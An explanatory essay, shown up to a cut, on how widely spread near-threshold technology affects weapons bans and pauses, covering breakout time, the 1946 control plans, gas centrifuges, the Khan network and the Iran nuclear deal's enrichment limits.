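# How widely spread near-threshold technology affects pauses and nonproliferation, and whether to restrict early or late

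## Why distance from the threshold matters

Governments and scientific bodies restrict dangerous technologies by signing treaties that ban a weapon, refusing to export the equipment for making it, or agreeing to pause a line of research. Each of these rules sets a threshold in a technology's development and forbids only what lies beyond it. Much of what remains legal is useful to civilians, and buyers of reactor fuel, industrial chemicals, laboratory methods and computer chips would resist a ban. A rule can therefore forbid the last step towards a weapon while every earlier step remains legal and becomes more common.

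In *Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules* (1976), the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter described how this had happened with nuclear weapons. Many countries that had promised not to make bombs could soon come "within hours of a bomb" without plainly breaking the promise, because suppliers let them have the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in bombs for civilian research and power. Inspectors checked whether a country had diverted this material to a forbidden use, and keeping a stock of it did not count as diversion. Wohlstetter compared these countries with the United States in the spring of 1947, then the world's only nuclear power. Its plutonium bombs were stored in pieces. Assembly, which involved gluing bulky explosives together with slow-drying adhesive, would have taken a skilled team several days, and the country had no such team at the time. By 1976 a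 country could be closer than that to exploding a plutonium weapon and still be keeping its agreements.

The threshold is the level of capability that a rule exists to keep actors from reaching, such as a finished bomb or enough material for one. Near-threshold capability is technology that would let actors reach the threshold with little more time, money or skill, and that they hold because the rule permits it or because it is common. A country has latency if it has the means to build a weapon but has not built one. Its breakout time is how long it would need to get from its permitted position to the threshold once it decided to. The response window is the part of the breakout time left for others to act after they detect the violation. A chokepoint is a scarce input, such as enriched uranium or advanced chips, that others can control to block the path to the threshold.

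### The enforcement condition

Keeping civilian and military work apart, Wohlstetter argued, takes more than detecting a breach. Other governments must learn of it early enough to do something about it. As arithmetic:

breakout time > time to detect + time to decide + time to act

Put another way, the response window has to be longer than the time others need to decide and act.

In an invented example, a country has a breakout time of 12 months. Inspectors need 3 months to notice a violation, other governments need 2 months to agree on an embargo on a part the country cannot make, and the embargo needs 4 months to stop the work. That comes to 9 months, which leaves 3 to spare. If progress in the country's civilian industry cuts its breakout time to 6 months and nothing else changes, governments still agree on the embargo in month 5, but it would stop the work only in month 9, 3 months after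 the country crosses the threshold.

Faster inspection would not be enough to make this rule work. Even if inspectors detected the violation on the first day, deciding and acting would take 6 months, the entire breakout time. Governments would have to decide faster, perhaps by agreeing on penalties in advance, or choose a quicker and rougher means, such as an air strike. The example also shows that a change in distance matters most when breakout time is close to response time. A 9-month response would be in time whether breakout took 36 months or 30, but a fall from 10 months to 8 would make it too late.

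Nuclear inspectors have worked with real figures of this kind for decades. In its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, estimates "conversion time", or how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Thomas Cochran, 2005) compares the agency's estimates with its goals for detecting a diversion.

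| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran checked the shortest estimate against the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. From production and shipping dates, he worked out that Los Alamos must have made the last of the bomb's uranium parts in nine days or less, so he considered 7 to 10 days reasonable for a state today. A one-month detection goal would then be too long to catch the work in progress. Shortening the goal would hardly help, because ten days would not be enough for the agency's staff to report to its governing board and for the board to report to the United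 Nations Security Council, let alone for diplomacy to have an effect. The estimates assume the worst case, in which the state has already prepared its workshops and built and tested every other part of the weapon, and a state without that preparation would need longer. Still, the table shows why negotiators care so much about the form in which a country holds its material, and why those negotiating the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed for a breakout time of about a year.

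Meeting the condition does not guarantee enforcement. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Fred Iklé (1960) pointed out that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to gain more from cheating than he will lose from the reaction. Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, returned to the point in a 1961 article, which Brad Roberts (2001) summarises in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. The article argued that if the injured countries merely restore the military balance that existed before the agreement, the violator ends up no worse off than if he had never signed, and may come out ahead if nobody notices. Iklé therefore wanted the injured countries to be visibly ready to go further and accept a renewed arms race, but he doubted that they would stay ready for long.

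Roberts adds a reason why deciding can take the longest. In a treaty with many members, a violation may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian states showed little interest in doing the same with Iraq. A long response window helps only if governments use it well. James Acton (2016), in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, records that the IAEA's board first found North Korea in breach of its obligations in 1994, twelve years before the country tested a bomb. He calls the finding a meaningful warning that other states failed to use effectively.

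### What changes when the technology spreads

Breakout time falls as near-threshold technology spreads, because actors are already closer to the threshold when they first break a rule. How far it falls depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and can't get from written instructions. A design can cross a border in seconds, but the skill of machining a difficult metal or keeping a cell culture alive usually moves with the people who have it. The crated bombs of 1947 suggest that an actor can own all the right equipment and still be far from the threshold. The United States had the plutonium and the design but lacked the skilled people to assemble the bombs. This barrier can weaken when a civilian industry trains more people, or when machines or software take over the skilled part of the work. 3D printing may be an example. Tristan Volpe argues in *Dual-use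 Distinguishability* that it could make weapons easier to produce and civilian motives harder to tell from military ones, though he also thinks the technology could come to reveal more about countries that want a bomb.

The number of actors to watch also rises. Roberts notes that in 1961 monitoring could mean pointing a few advanced instruments at Soviet test sites, while the treaties of 2001 required attention to many kinds of activity in a very large number of countries. By Acton's 2016 figures, fifteen states ran plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the two most sensitive processes. Seventy-one states and Taiwan held enough nuclear material for the IAEA to class their activities as significant, and about 110 states could make at least some of the non-nuclear components. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each state within reach of a weapon has a 1% chance of trying to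 build one in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one tries is then about 14% a year with 15 such states and about 67% with 110. The 1% might also rise, since, as Wohlstetter warned, a country that lawfully acquires bomb material makes its regional adversaries want the same.

Spread also makes a violation look more like ordinary activity, so it takes longer to detect. A nuclear test either happens or does not, but the chemical and biological treaties permit defensive work and forbid offensive work, and both can use the same rooms and equipment. *Proving the Negative* (Mark Daley, 2026) gives the example of a fermenter that may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a building whose owner has commercial secrets to keep from inspectors. Spread therefore affects both sides of the enforcement condition, by shortening the time available and lengthening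 the time that others need.

### Who the rule binds, and what it asks of them

States and small groups pose different problems. A state can build industrial plants, hide them and withstand pressure, but it also has territory, trade and a government that others can threaten. Inspections of states therefore work mainly by deterrence, and Acton repeats a common comparison of nuclear safeguards to burglar alarms rather than door locks. A terrorist group may have little to lose. Acton says most experts agree that such groups could not make plutonium or highly enriched uranium themselves, so governments concentrate on locking the material away. Police can raid a small group's laboratory without waiting for the Security Council, but the group may give no sign of its work until it uses the weapon. If a weapon needs a large plant, a rule that binds states covers nearly everyone who could build one.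 If a rented room and a published method are enough, that rule leaves out small groups, and controlling them depends on whether they must still buy something scarce.

Nonproliferation and a pause also differ in what they demand. Under nonproliferation, some actors have the weapon and others may not acquire it. A pause is an agreed or imposed stop to everyone's further development, for a set time or until certain conditions are met. Nonproliferation leaves the holders strong enough to enforce the rule, but it creates a lasting grievance. Acton reports that many states without nuclear weapons object to tighter inspections because the nuclear powers have not disarmed as they promised. A pause treats its parties more equally but is in some ways more fragile. The leaders in the field are best placed to break it because they can resume from just short of the threshold, and whoever breaks it first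 gets something that no one else has. Permitted work in neighbouring fields may also keep shortening the breakout time, so that a margin that was comfortable at the signing shrinks without any violation.

Daley sees the same weakness in an agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor large AI training runs. A state that expects a lead in AI to bring a lasting and decisive advantage has no reason to join. He also applies the timing condition, arguing that a system that discovers a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

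### The Collingridge dilemma

If closeness to the threshold makes a rule hard to enforce, that favors restricting early, while few actors are close. The British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty with restricting early in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Audley Genus and Andy Stirling (2018), quotes his account. Early on, people can control a technology, but they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". Firms, users and public bodies have by then built their plans around the technology, which Collingridge called entrenchment.

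His remedy was to prefer decisions that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be wrong: keep several technical options open, avoid large fixed costs, choose many small units over a few large ones, and keep monitoring after the decision. This advice favours early, reversible restrictions, because nobody can recall a method or a design once thousands of people hold copies. Governments can lift a temporary stop if they find there was no danger, although they cannot recover the lost time. The advice does not show that the benefits of an early restriction outweigh its harms, because most technologies never turn out to need one.

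Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but less severe than its simplest statement implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, compares cases from some forty years of regulation. Many new technologies do harm in familiar ways, through pollutants whose effects chemists already understand, so regulators can know what to look for before the damage occurs. Civil aviation and nuclear power were harder to understand in advance, but competent organisations ran them at a limited number of facilities or to highly standardised designs, and regulators could build heavy precaution into the whole system. Control proved hardest where scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm in something already widely used, as with ozone-depleting chemicals, and where the technology was diffuse and loosely defined. The article puts synthetic biology and artificial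 intelligence in the last group.

These successes mostly concern accidents and pollution, which nobody sets out to cause, and the article lists the diversion of nuclear material to weapons among the unresolved risks. Weapons also change the early half of the dilemma. After 1945 everyone knew what an atomic bomb would do, but not how close a given civilian technology would bring its owners to one. A government can therefore understand the harm and still restrict the technology too late.

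### Supply, demand and four questions

The rules discussed so far are mostly supply-side controls, which deny actors materials, equipment or knowledge. Acton distinguishes three strategies that advanced nuclear states have followed with a new technology: developing it and refusing to share it, developing it and selling it under conditions such as inspection, or refraining from developing it and urging others to do the same. The alternative is to reduce demand for the weapon, for instance through an alliance that makes it unnecessary or a trade agreement that makes it expensive. Supply and demand are linked, as Wohlstetter's point about regional adversaries shows. But low demand can keep a rule working after supply controls no longer do. Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than nuclear technology. Acton gives inspections an important part of the credit, but a state that can build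 a bomb also has to want one before its breakout time matters.

Whether a rule against a dangerous technology can hold therefore turns on four questions:

- How far, in time, money and skill, does common or permitted technology stand from the threshold?
- Does the rest of the path run through a chokepoint, and who controls it?
- How much warning would a violation give, measured against the time that others need to decide and act?
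- How strongly do the actors within reach want the weapon, and can anyone change that?

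## Nuclear weapons: from the 1946 control plan to states that could build a bomb

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and no other country had the plants needed to build one. This was the best chance for an easy early restriction. The US government had already promised to seek international control, and it asked five consultants to work out a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company, chaired the group. Its members included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. The group answered to a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and historians call its work the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

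### Ownership instead of inspection

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) set out to design an inspection system but gave up on it. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, they concluded unanimously that a treaty against the bomb would give no security if countries kept their own atomic industries and were only subject to inspection. Civilian power and bombs needed the same mines, refineries and plants for most of the production process, so a government that decided to build a bomb would already have most of what it needed. Inspection on the necessary scale also looked unworkable. By one estimate, a single plant for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion, the main wartime method, would have needed 300 inspectors, who would have had to check people as well as meters. Few good scientists would have wanted the job, and inspectors who did no research of their own would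 not have recognised a factory built on an unfamiliar principle.

They proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations carry out all dangerous activities itself. They called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve any one of three problems: obtaining the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 (the form of uranium that bombs use), and making that material into a weapon. The Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and it alone would study atomic explosives. Countries and companies could use radioactive tracers, run small research reactors and, in time, generate power with fuel leased from the Authority.

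This arrangement would have made violations much easier to recognise. Any uranium mine or enrichment plant outside the Authority's hands would have been illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have had to find it. Under an ordinary ban, an inspector at a mine also has to work out what the owner means to do with the ore.

A government could still have seized the Authority's plants on its own soil, so the consultants wanted to spread the plants among countries and keep stocks of bomb material small. A seizure would have been obvious at once, and according to Famous Trials' reprint of *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the government would then have needed "a year or more" to make enough weapons to affect a war. In terms of the enforcement condition, detection would have taken a day, leaving nearly the whole year as the response window. Other countries,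 with similar plants on their own soil, could have spent that year arming themselves. The estimate is much longer than the IAEA's 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal, partly because the Authority would have kept little material in a form so easy to use in a bomb. The consultants were also estimating the time needed to make a militarily useful number of bombs, rather than only the first, as the IAEA does.

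The plan relied on controlling uranium, the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants wrote that protection would have been vastly more difficult if clay or iron had served as well. The plan also relied on the hope that reactor fuel could be "denatured", or mixed with other material so that it would not work in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the attempts at control between 1944 and 1951, point out that denaturing cannot do what people then believed. Diluting uranium-235 with ordinary uranium makes it unusable in a bomb only until somebody enriches it again, so the protection depended on how difficult enrichment was. The consultants partly anticipated such a mistake. They warned that the line between safe and dangerous work "will not stay fixed", and they gave the Authority its own laboratories so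 that it would be the first to know when the line had moved.

### Why control failed with only one nuclear power

Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, changed it first. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the Authority still managed every plant that could make bomb material in dangerous quantities, but Baruch made punishment central. He wanted penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible, with no veto over them for permanent members of the Security Council. His reason was that another country starting from nothing might need several years to produce a bomb, but once the Authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized one might need 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

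By Baruch's own figures, the plan would have shortened other countries' breakout time but made any violation obvious. That trade is worthwhile only if governments act on the warning, and Baruch expected a Security Council veto to stop them. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the Commerce Secretary, Henry Wallace, all thought he was focusing on the wrong obstacle, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Council did.

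The order of the steps caused more trouble. Baruch's version began with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, while the United States went on making bombs until the whole system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then walked away. Wallace made the same complaint at the time, saying that the only two cards the Soviet Union had to play were American ignorance of its science and of its ore. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan that reversed the order. All countries would renounce the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, the Security Council veto would stay, and each country would punish violators under its own laws. Since only the United States had any stocks, it would have disarmed first.

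At the end of December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none to approve a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan failed without Soviet support because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Neither government had much reason to regret this. The United States was bringing its soldiers home from Europe and counted on the bomb to offset the Soviet army. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, records that it would not give up that deterrent without controls it considered adequate. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Joseph Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. In Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway quotes Gromyko's judgement, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Inspection raised another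 problem that no wording of the plan could solve. Any survey thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which sites to bomb, and the Soviet Union had no bomb to deter them.

American officials also thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union had too little good ore, and one war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science policy, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, so the response window lasted about four years, and the United States did not know at the time that it was open. Some generals and writers had wanted to use force before the test, but the public was tired of war, and Washington knew so little about the Soviet programme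 that the test surprised most of its intelligence staff.

A wide gap between the leader and everyone else makes a ban easier to police, but in 1946 it made a ban harder to agree on. The United States had a weapon to surrender while the Soviet Union had only secrets, and they could not find a sequence of steps that kept both of them safe throughout. Zaidi and Dafoe list parity in both nuclear and conventional arms among the conditions under which control might have succeeded. They doubt that cleverer diplomacy would have been enough, though they warn against reading too much into a single case that one large shock might have changed. There was an earlier opportunity in the summer of 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks before anyone had a bomb. Roosevelt's main concern after the meeting was whether Bohr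 was a security risk. Nobody can say whether Stalin would have responded, but after Hiroshima he was racing to build his own bomb.

### How the gas centrifuge moved the threshold closer

After 1946, countries kept their own atomic industries and inspectors watched them, an arrangement the consultants had advised against. For about two decades, the difficulty of the work made up for much of the weakness in this arrangement. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes making the bomb material as the most difficult step in building a weapon. A country can make this material by breeding plutonium in a reactor or by enriching uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235 far above its natural level.

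The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, pumping a uranium gas through a series of porous barriers. A gas centrifuge enriches it by spinning the gas in a tube at very high speed, so that the slightly heavier atoms crowd towards the wall and the lighter uranium-235 collects nearer the middle. Each machine separates only a little, so operators connect many of them in a chain. The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes a comparison of the two methods by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser.

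| | Oak Ridge diffusion plant, 1940s | Basic centrifuge plant, 1960s design |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | about 12,000 at the wartime peak | a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians |
| Size | 44 acres under one roof | a high-school cafeteria |
| Electricity | nearly three times the use of Detroit | one diesel generator |

The centrifuge plant in this comparison makes enough material for one bomb a year, and Kemp thought it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Oak Ridge had a far larger output, so the gain per bomb is smaller than the table suggests, but a government that wants its first weapon does not need that much material.

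Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries to assess how hard centrifuges are to build. He told MIT News in *3 Questions* that he had studied 21 programmes, which is consistent if one country ran two. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries and used once-secret American and British studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources, which many or most developing countries could now assemble. By his account, technology was a real barrier in the 1950s but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s, because ordinary engineering and machine tools improved while the requirements of the basic centrifuge stayed the same.

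Kemp concludes that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled material. This goes somewhat beyond his sample, since the countries that chose to develop centrifuges were probably more capable than average. The one remaining obstacle he allows for is that a state must know how to run a research programme. Libya failed at this, and perhaps Iraq did too.

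His point about secrecy may matter more than the cost. A small building that draws little power gives outsiders little to notice. Suppose a state spends two years developing a simple centrifuge and another year enriching uranium for a bomb. Other governments would have ample time to respond if they knew from the start, but none if they learned of the programme only when the state tested a weapon. A seizure under the 1946 plan would have meant a shorter breakout time but given other governments much longer to respond.

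Kemp infers from this that institutions built to control technology will no longer be enough, and that governments should address why states want the bomb. Peter Jenkins, in LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reads him as calling for less dependence on supply-side controls and more effort to influence motives. Kemp told MIT News that technological barriers can still add to the difficulties of states whose institutions already hold them back.

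### The Khan network and the difficulty of using what one has bought

The sale of centrifuges on a black market did not produce a string of new nuclear powers, so having the technology does not by itself determine whether a state builds a bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. He built a network of suppliers for Pakistan's programme and later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, uses the case to argue that the spread of a technology can slow the spread of the weapon.

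Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, divides the process into four stages. In diffusion, new users gain access to a technology. In adoption, they put it into production, which requires tacit knowledge, suitable industry and competent organisations. In integration, they rebuild their existing programme around it. In stabilisation, others respond, for example with arms control or stronger norms against the weapon. Export controls and sabotage can also disrupt the process. Montgomery thinks the later stages offset much of diffusion's effect, though most alarm about new technology concerns diffusion alone.

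Pakistan's trouble began with the plans Khan stole. Urenco had already abandoned the design, and Khan's copy was incomplete and partly wrong. It gave dimensions and materials without the designers' reasons for choosing them, so the Pakistani engineers could not easily tell which details mattered. The machine was also demanding. It joined several spinning tubes with flexible bellows and ran at "supercritical" speed, so it had to accelerate through speeds at which the rotor naturally shakes. Pakistan had been working on a simpler machine with a single tube that stayed below those speeds, but it dropped that project for Khan's and had to revise its enrichment plans. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its final design, against an average of two for countries that developed a simple machine themselves.

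Khan's customers inherited the design but had less industry to build it with. Khan later said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how. Libya received used and broken parts, and its government may have wanted the programme mostly to bargain with. Iran saw that the original machine was poor but did not test its first centrifuge of a new design until 2009.

The network also exposed its customers, because everyone was buying the same parts. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya. They tracked one consignment from the factory, which led to the interception in 2003 of the ship carrying it, the *BBC China*. The discovery revealed Pakistan's suppliers and parts of the customers' plans, prompted tighter export controls, and helped those who later sabotaged Iran's centrifuges, most famously with the Stuxnet computer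 virus.

Montgomery calls the net result a success for nonproliferation. The claim is plausible for Pakistan, because the stolen plans displaced a simpler route that was available. It is weaker for Libya, which would probably have had no centrifuges without Khan. Montgomery treats North Korea as a different case. It chose Khan's better design, the P-2, moved quickly to make the parts at home, and was probably doing so by 2009. Khan did not speed up North Korea's first test, in 2006, which used plutonium, but the centrifuges have since helped to enlarge its arsenal.

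Kemp and Montgomery draw opposite conclusions from the same two figures. The six years show how badly a country can do when it copies a complicated machine from someone else's drawings, while the two years show how quickly it can move if it starts with a simple one. Kemp worries about the second case. A state that builds its own simple centrifuge from common materials also avoids the distinctive purchases that exposed Khan's customers. Such purchases can also mislead. North Korea's order for aluminium tubes of a particular size did point to centrifuges, but the tubes that Iraq ordered turned out to be for rocket motors.

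A building full of centrifuges still gives off heat, whoever made them, and Montgomery says this heat probably led to the discovery of a secret North Korean enrichment site at Kangson. He expects newer technologies to have similarly mixed effects. 3D printing might let a state make centrifuge parts with fewer purchases, but the printers need skilled operators and special metal powders, and orders for those powders could become the next warning sign. Artificial intelligence might speed up the design of parts but also help analysts find the factories. He cites disappointing trials of that second use, but they date from about 2021 and provide little evidence about current systems.

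### Why most capable states have no bomb

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) introduced a dataset of which countries had the capacity to build nuclear weapons in each year from 1939 to 2012. The main sign of this capacity is a plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. It lists 31 countries that had the capacity at some point, ten of which went on to acquire weapons. (Acton's count of fifteen is lower mainly because many countries had closed their plants by 2016.) South Africa later dismantled its bombs, which leaves nine nuclear-armed states today.

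Twenty-one countries therefore came close and stopped. Some of the ten that built bombs had built their plants for that purpose, so we can learn little from them about how latency affects a country that acquires it for other reasons. Among countries that wanted nuclear power or a general insurance policy, the share that went on to build a bomb must be lower than ten in 31.

One common explanation is that allies made the bomb unnecessary. Kemp emphasises this, arguing that most states would rather keep their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States than have a weapon, especially if nobody is threatening them. West Germany and Japan, which explored the option and stopped, fit the argument well, but Britain and France tested bombs in 1952 and 1960 while in NATO. Sweden and Switzerland had no formal ally and stopped anyway. Montgomery describes all four countries that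 stopped, along with Australia, as lacking a strong strategic motive, and says the same of Brazil and Argentina, which went further before giving up. A country can lack a motive because it has an ally or because its neighbours don't threaten it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, rests on a bargain. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members gave up the bomb and accepted inspection, and in return the treaty affirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology. That right has no exception for enrichment, so a member can lawfully approach the threshold of building a bomb. It can also leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The treaty therefore allows states to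 run dangerous plants under inspection, an arrangement that the 1946 consultants considered hopeless.

The treaty's record is better than the consultants would have predicted. No country that joined as a non-nuclear state has tested a bomb while still a member. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, South Africa joined after dismantling its weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal more than three years before its first test. But a government that intends to build a bomb has good reason not to join, so the record partly reflects which countries signed. Iraq and Libya joined and ran secret programmes anyway. The treaty helps most clearly by giving each member some assurance that its neighbours are not building a bomb, which weakens one of the main reasons for wanting one. The consultants had assumed that rivalry between countries with atomic industries was inevitable and would wreck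 any inspection system. They were right about the United States and the Soviet Union, but the rivalry between most other pairs of countries never became strong enough to do this.

The effect of norms is harder to test. The UN General Assembly called for the elimination of atomic weapons in its first resolution, in January 1946. Four more countries tested bombs over the next eighteen years, so disapproval alone did little at first. It may have mattered more once nearly every country had signed the NPT and building a bomb meant breaking a promise. Kemp describes this norm partly as something still to be built, and hopes that leaders who seek nuclear weapons will one day face the same revulsion as those who use chemical weapons.

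Cost deters states from building a bomb less than one might expect. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian's estimate that the Soviet programme cost more than the American one, even though the war had devastated the Soviet Union. Pakistan and North Korea also built bombs while poor. Kemp's $20 million covers only an enrichment plant and leaves out the weapon, the missiles and any sanctions, but even a much larger sum would not stop a government that believed its survival was at stake. Cost probably mattered most to governments that had only a weak wish for a bomb.

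A government's competence also matters, and the world may have been lucky in this respect. Montgomery cites research showing that one-man dictatorships tend to seek nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often, because they manage large technical projects badly. If the states that most want the bomb are often the worst at building one, cheap centrifuges will produce fewer nuclear-armed states than a list of capable countries suggests. But North Korea built the bomb under this kind of dictatorship, so other countries can't count on such governments to fail.

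The remaining explanation is that latency is useful in itself. Attacking or threatening a latent state risks pushing it into building the weapon, and an ally that wants it to stay non-nuclear has a reason to keep it content. Fuhrmann and Tkach offer preliminary evidence that countries able to build a bomb are less likely to become targets in military disputes. Such countries also tend to be rich, well armed and well connected, any of which might deter an attacker, so latency may not be the cause. If latency does deter attacks, it helps explain why so many governments have stopped short of building a bomb, since they already have part of the benefit without the sanctions or the arms race. It would also give other governments a reason to come just as close.

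Kemp considers a world of states that could build a bomb "highly preferable" to one in which they have arsenals under military control. The drawback is that motives can change faster than capabilities. An alliance can weaken within a few years, and a neighbour can become a threat even sooner, while engineers will still know how to build a centrifuge. A forecast based only on states' technical distance from a bomb would have predicted about three times as many nuclear powers as there are. That distance still matters for the few states that are both able to build a bomb and suspected of wanting one. Other governments cannot count on these states' restraint, so they have tried to lengthen the breakout time, as they did with Iran.

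## Uranium enrichment and the Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear industry and unusually close inspection, and the other side lifted many of its sanctions. Iran already had thousands of centrifuges and the engineers to build more, so it was too late to keep the technology away from it. The negotiators instead tried to keep Iran about a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium (about 90% uranium-235) for one bomb. Official figures for Iran's breakout time cover only the time needed to produce that uranium and exclude the work of turning it into a weapon.

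### What the deal limited

The time a plant needs to produce a bomb's worth of material depends on how much enrichment work remains and how fast the centrifuges do it:

breakout time = work remaining ÷ work the centrifuges do per year

The deal limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium and its capacity to produce more uranium and plutonium for weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, Iran could hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, enriched to no more than 3.67% uranium-235, about the level used in power reactors. Both limits were to last fifteen years. Iran also had to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100, all of its oldest model, and for ten years it could enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them. It had to stop enriching uranium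 at Fordow, a plant built inside a mountain, and redesign a reactor at Arak so that it would produce far less plutonium.

Each of these limits would have been weak without the others. Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb quickly on a few centrifuges if it had a large stock of enriched uranium, or in months from natural uranium if it had enough centrifuges. The permitted stock, enriched to weapons grade, would have yielded less than a third of what the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb. Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium on slow centrifuges.

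The inspections covered the supply chain as well as the plants. IAEA inspectors could visit the main enrichment plant, at Natanz, every day, and could monitor Iran's uranium mills for 25 years and its centrifuge workshops for 20. To run a secret plant, Iran would have had to hide the uranium and centrifuges as well as the building. As under the 1946 plan, a centrifuge workshop outside the system would have been a violation in itself. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, the agreement's dispute procedure let it delay inspectors for at most 24 days.

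### Why 20% is close to 90%

The percentages give a misleading idea of how far a stock of uranium is from bomb grade. In every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, and enrichment consists of removing the other 993. To reach 3.67%, the centrifuges remove about 809 of them. By 20% they have removed 965, and by 60% about 988, which leaves only four more to remove on the way to 90%. (This ignores the uranium-235 lost along the way.)

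Engineers measure enrichment effort in units of separative work, calculated with a standard formula from the uranium-235 content of the starting material, the product and the waste. The table gives the results for one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90%, with 0.3% uranium-235 left in the waste. The last column is based on a hypothetical plant that needs exactly a year to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium. It shows how long the same machines would take if they started with partly enriched uranium.

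| Starting material | Work needed per kg of 90% uranium | Share of work already done | Time at the imagined plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 193 units | none | 1 year |
| 3.67% (the deal's limit) | 69 | 64% | a little over 4 months |
| 20% | 18.5 | 90% | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 4.5 | 98% | 9 days |

These times assume that the plant has enough starting material and loses no time rearranging its centrifuges, so they are not forecasts. They show how breakout time can fall from a year to little more than a week without adding centrifuges. Enriching uranium to 3.67% for reactor fuel already takes almost two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade, which is why the deal limited the amount of enriched uranium as well as the enrichment level.

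### Why the negotiators chose a year

Before the deal, the Obama administration estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months. In remarks quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on Obama's National Security Council, later explained that the administration sought a longer one to allow time "to generate an international response to any Iranian move to build weapons".

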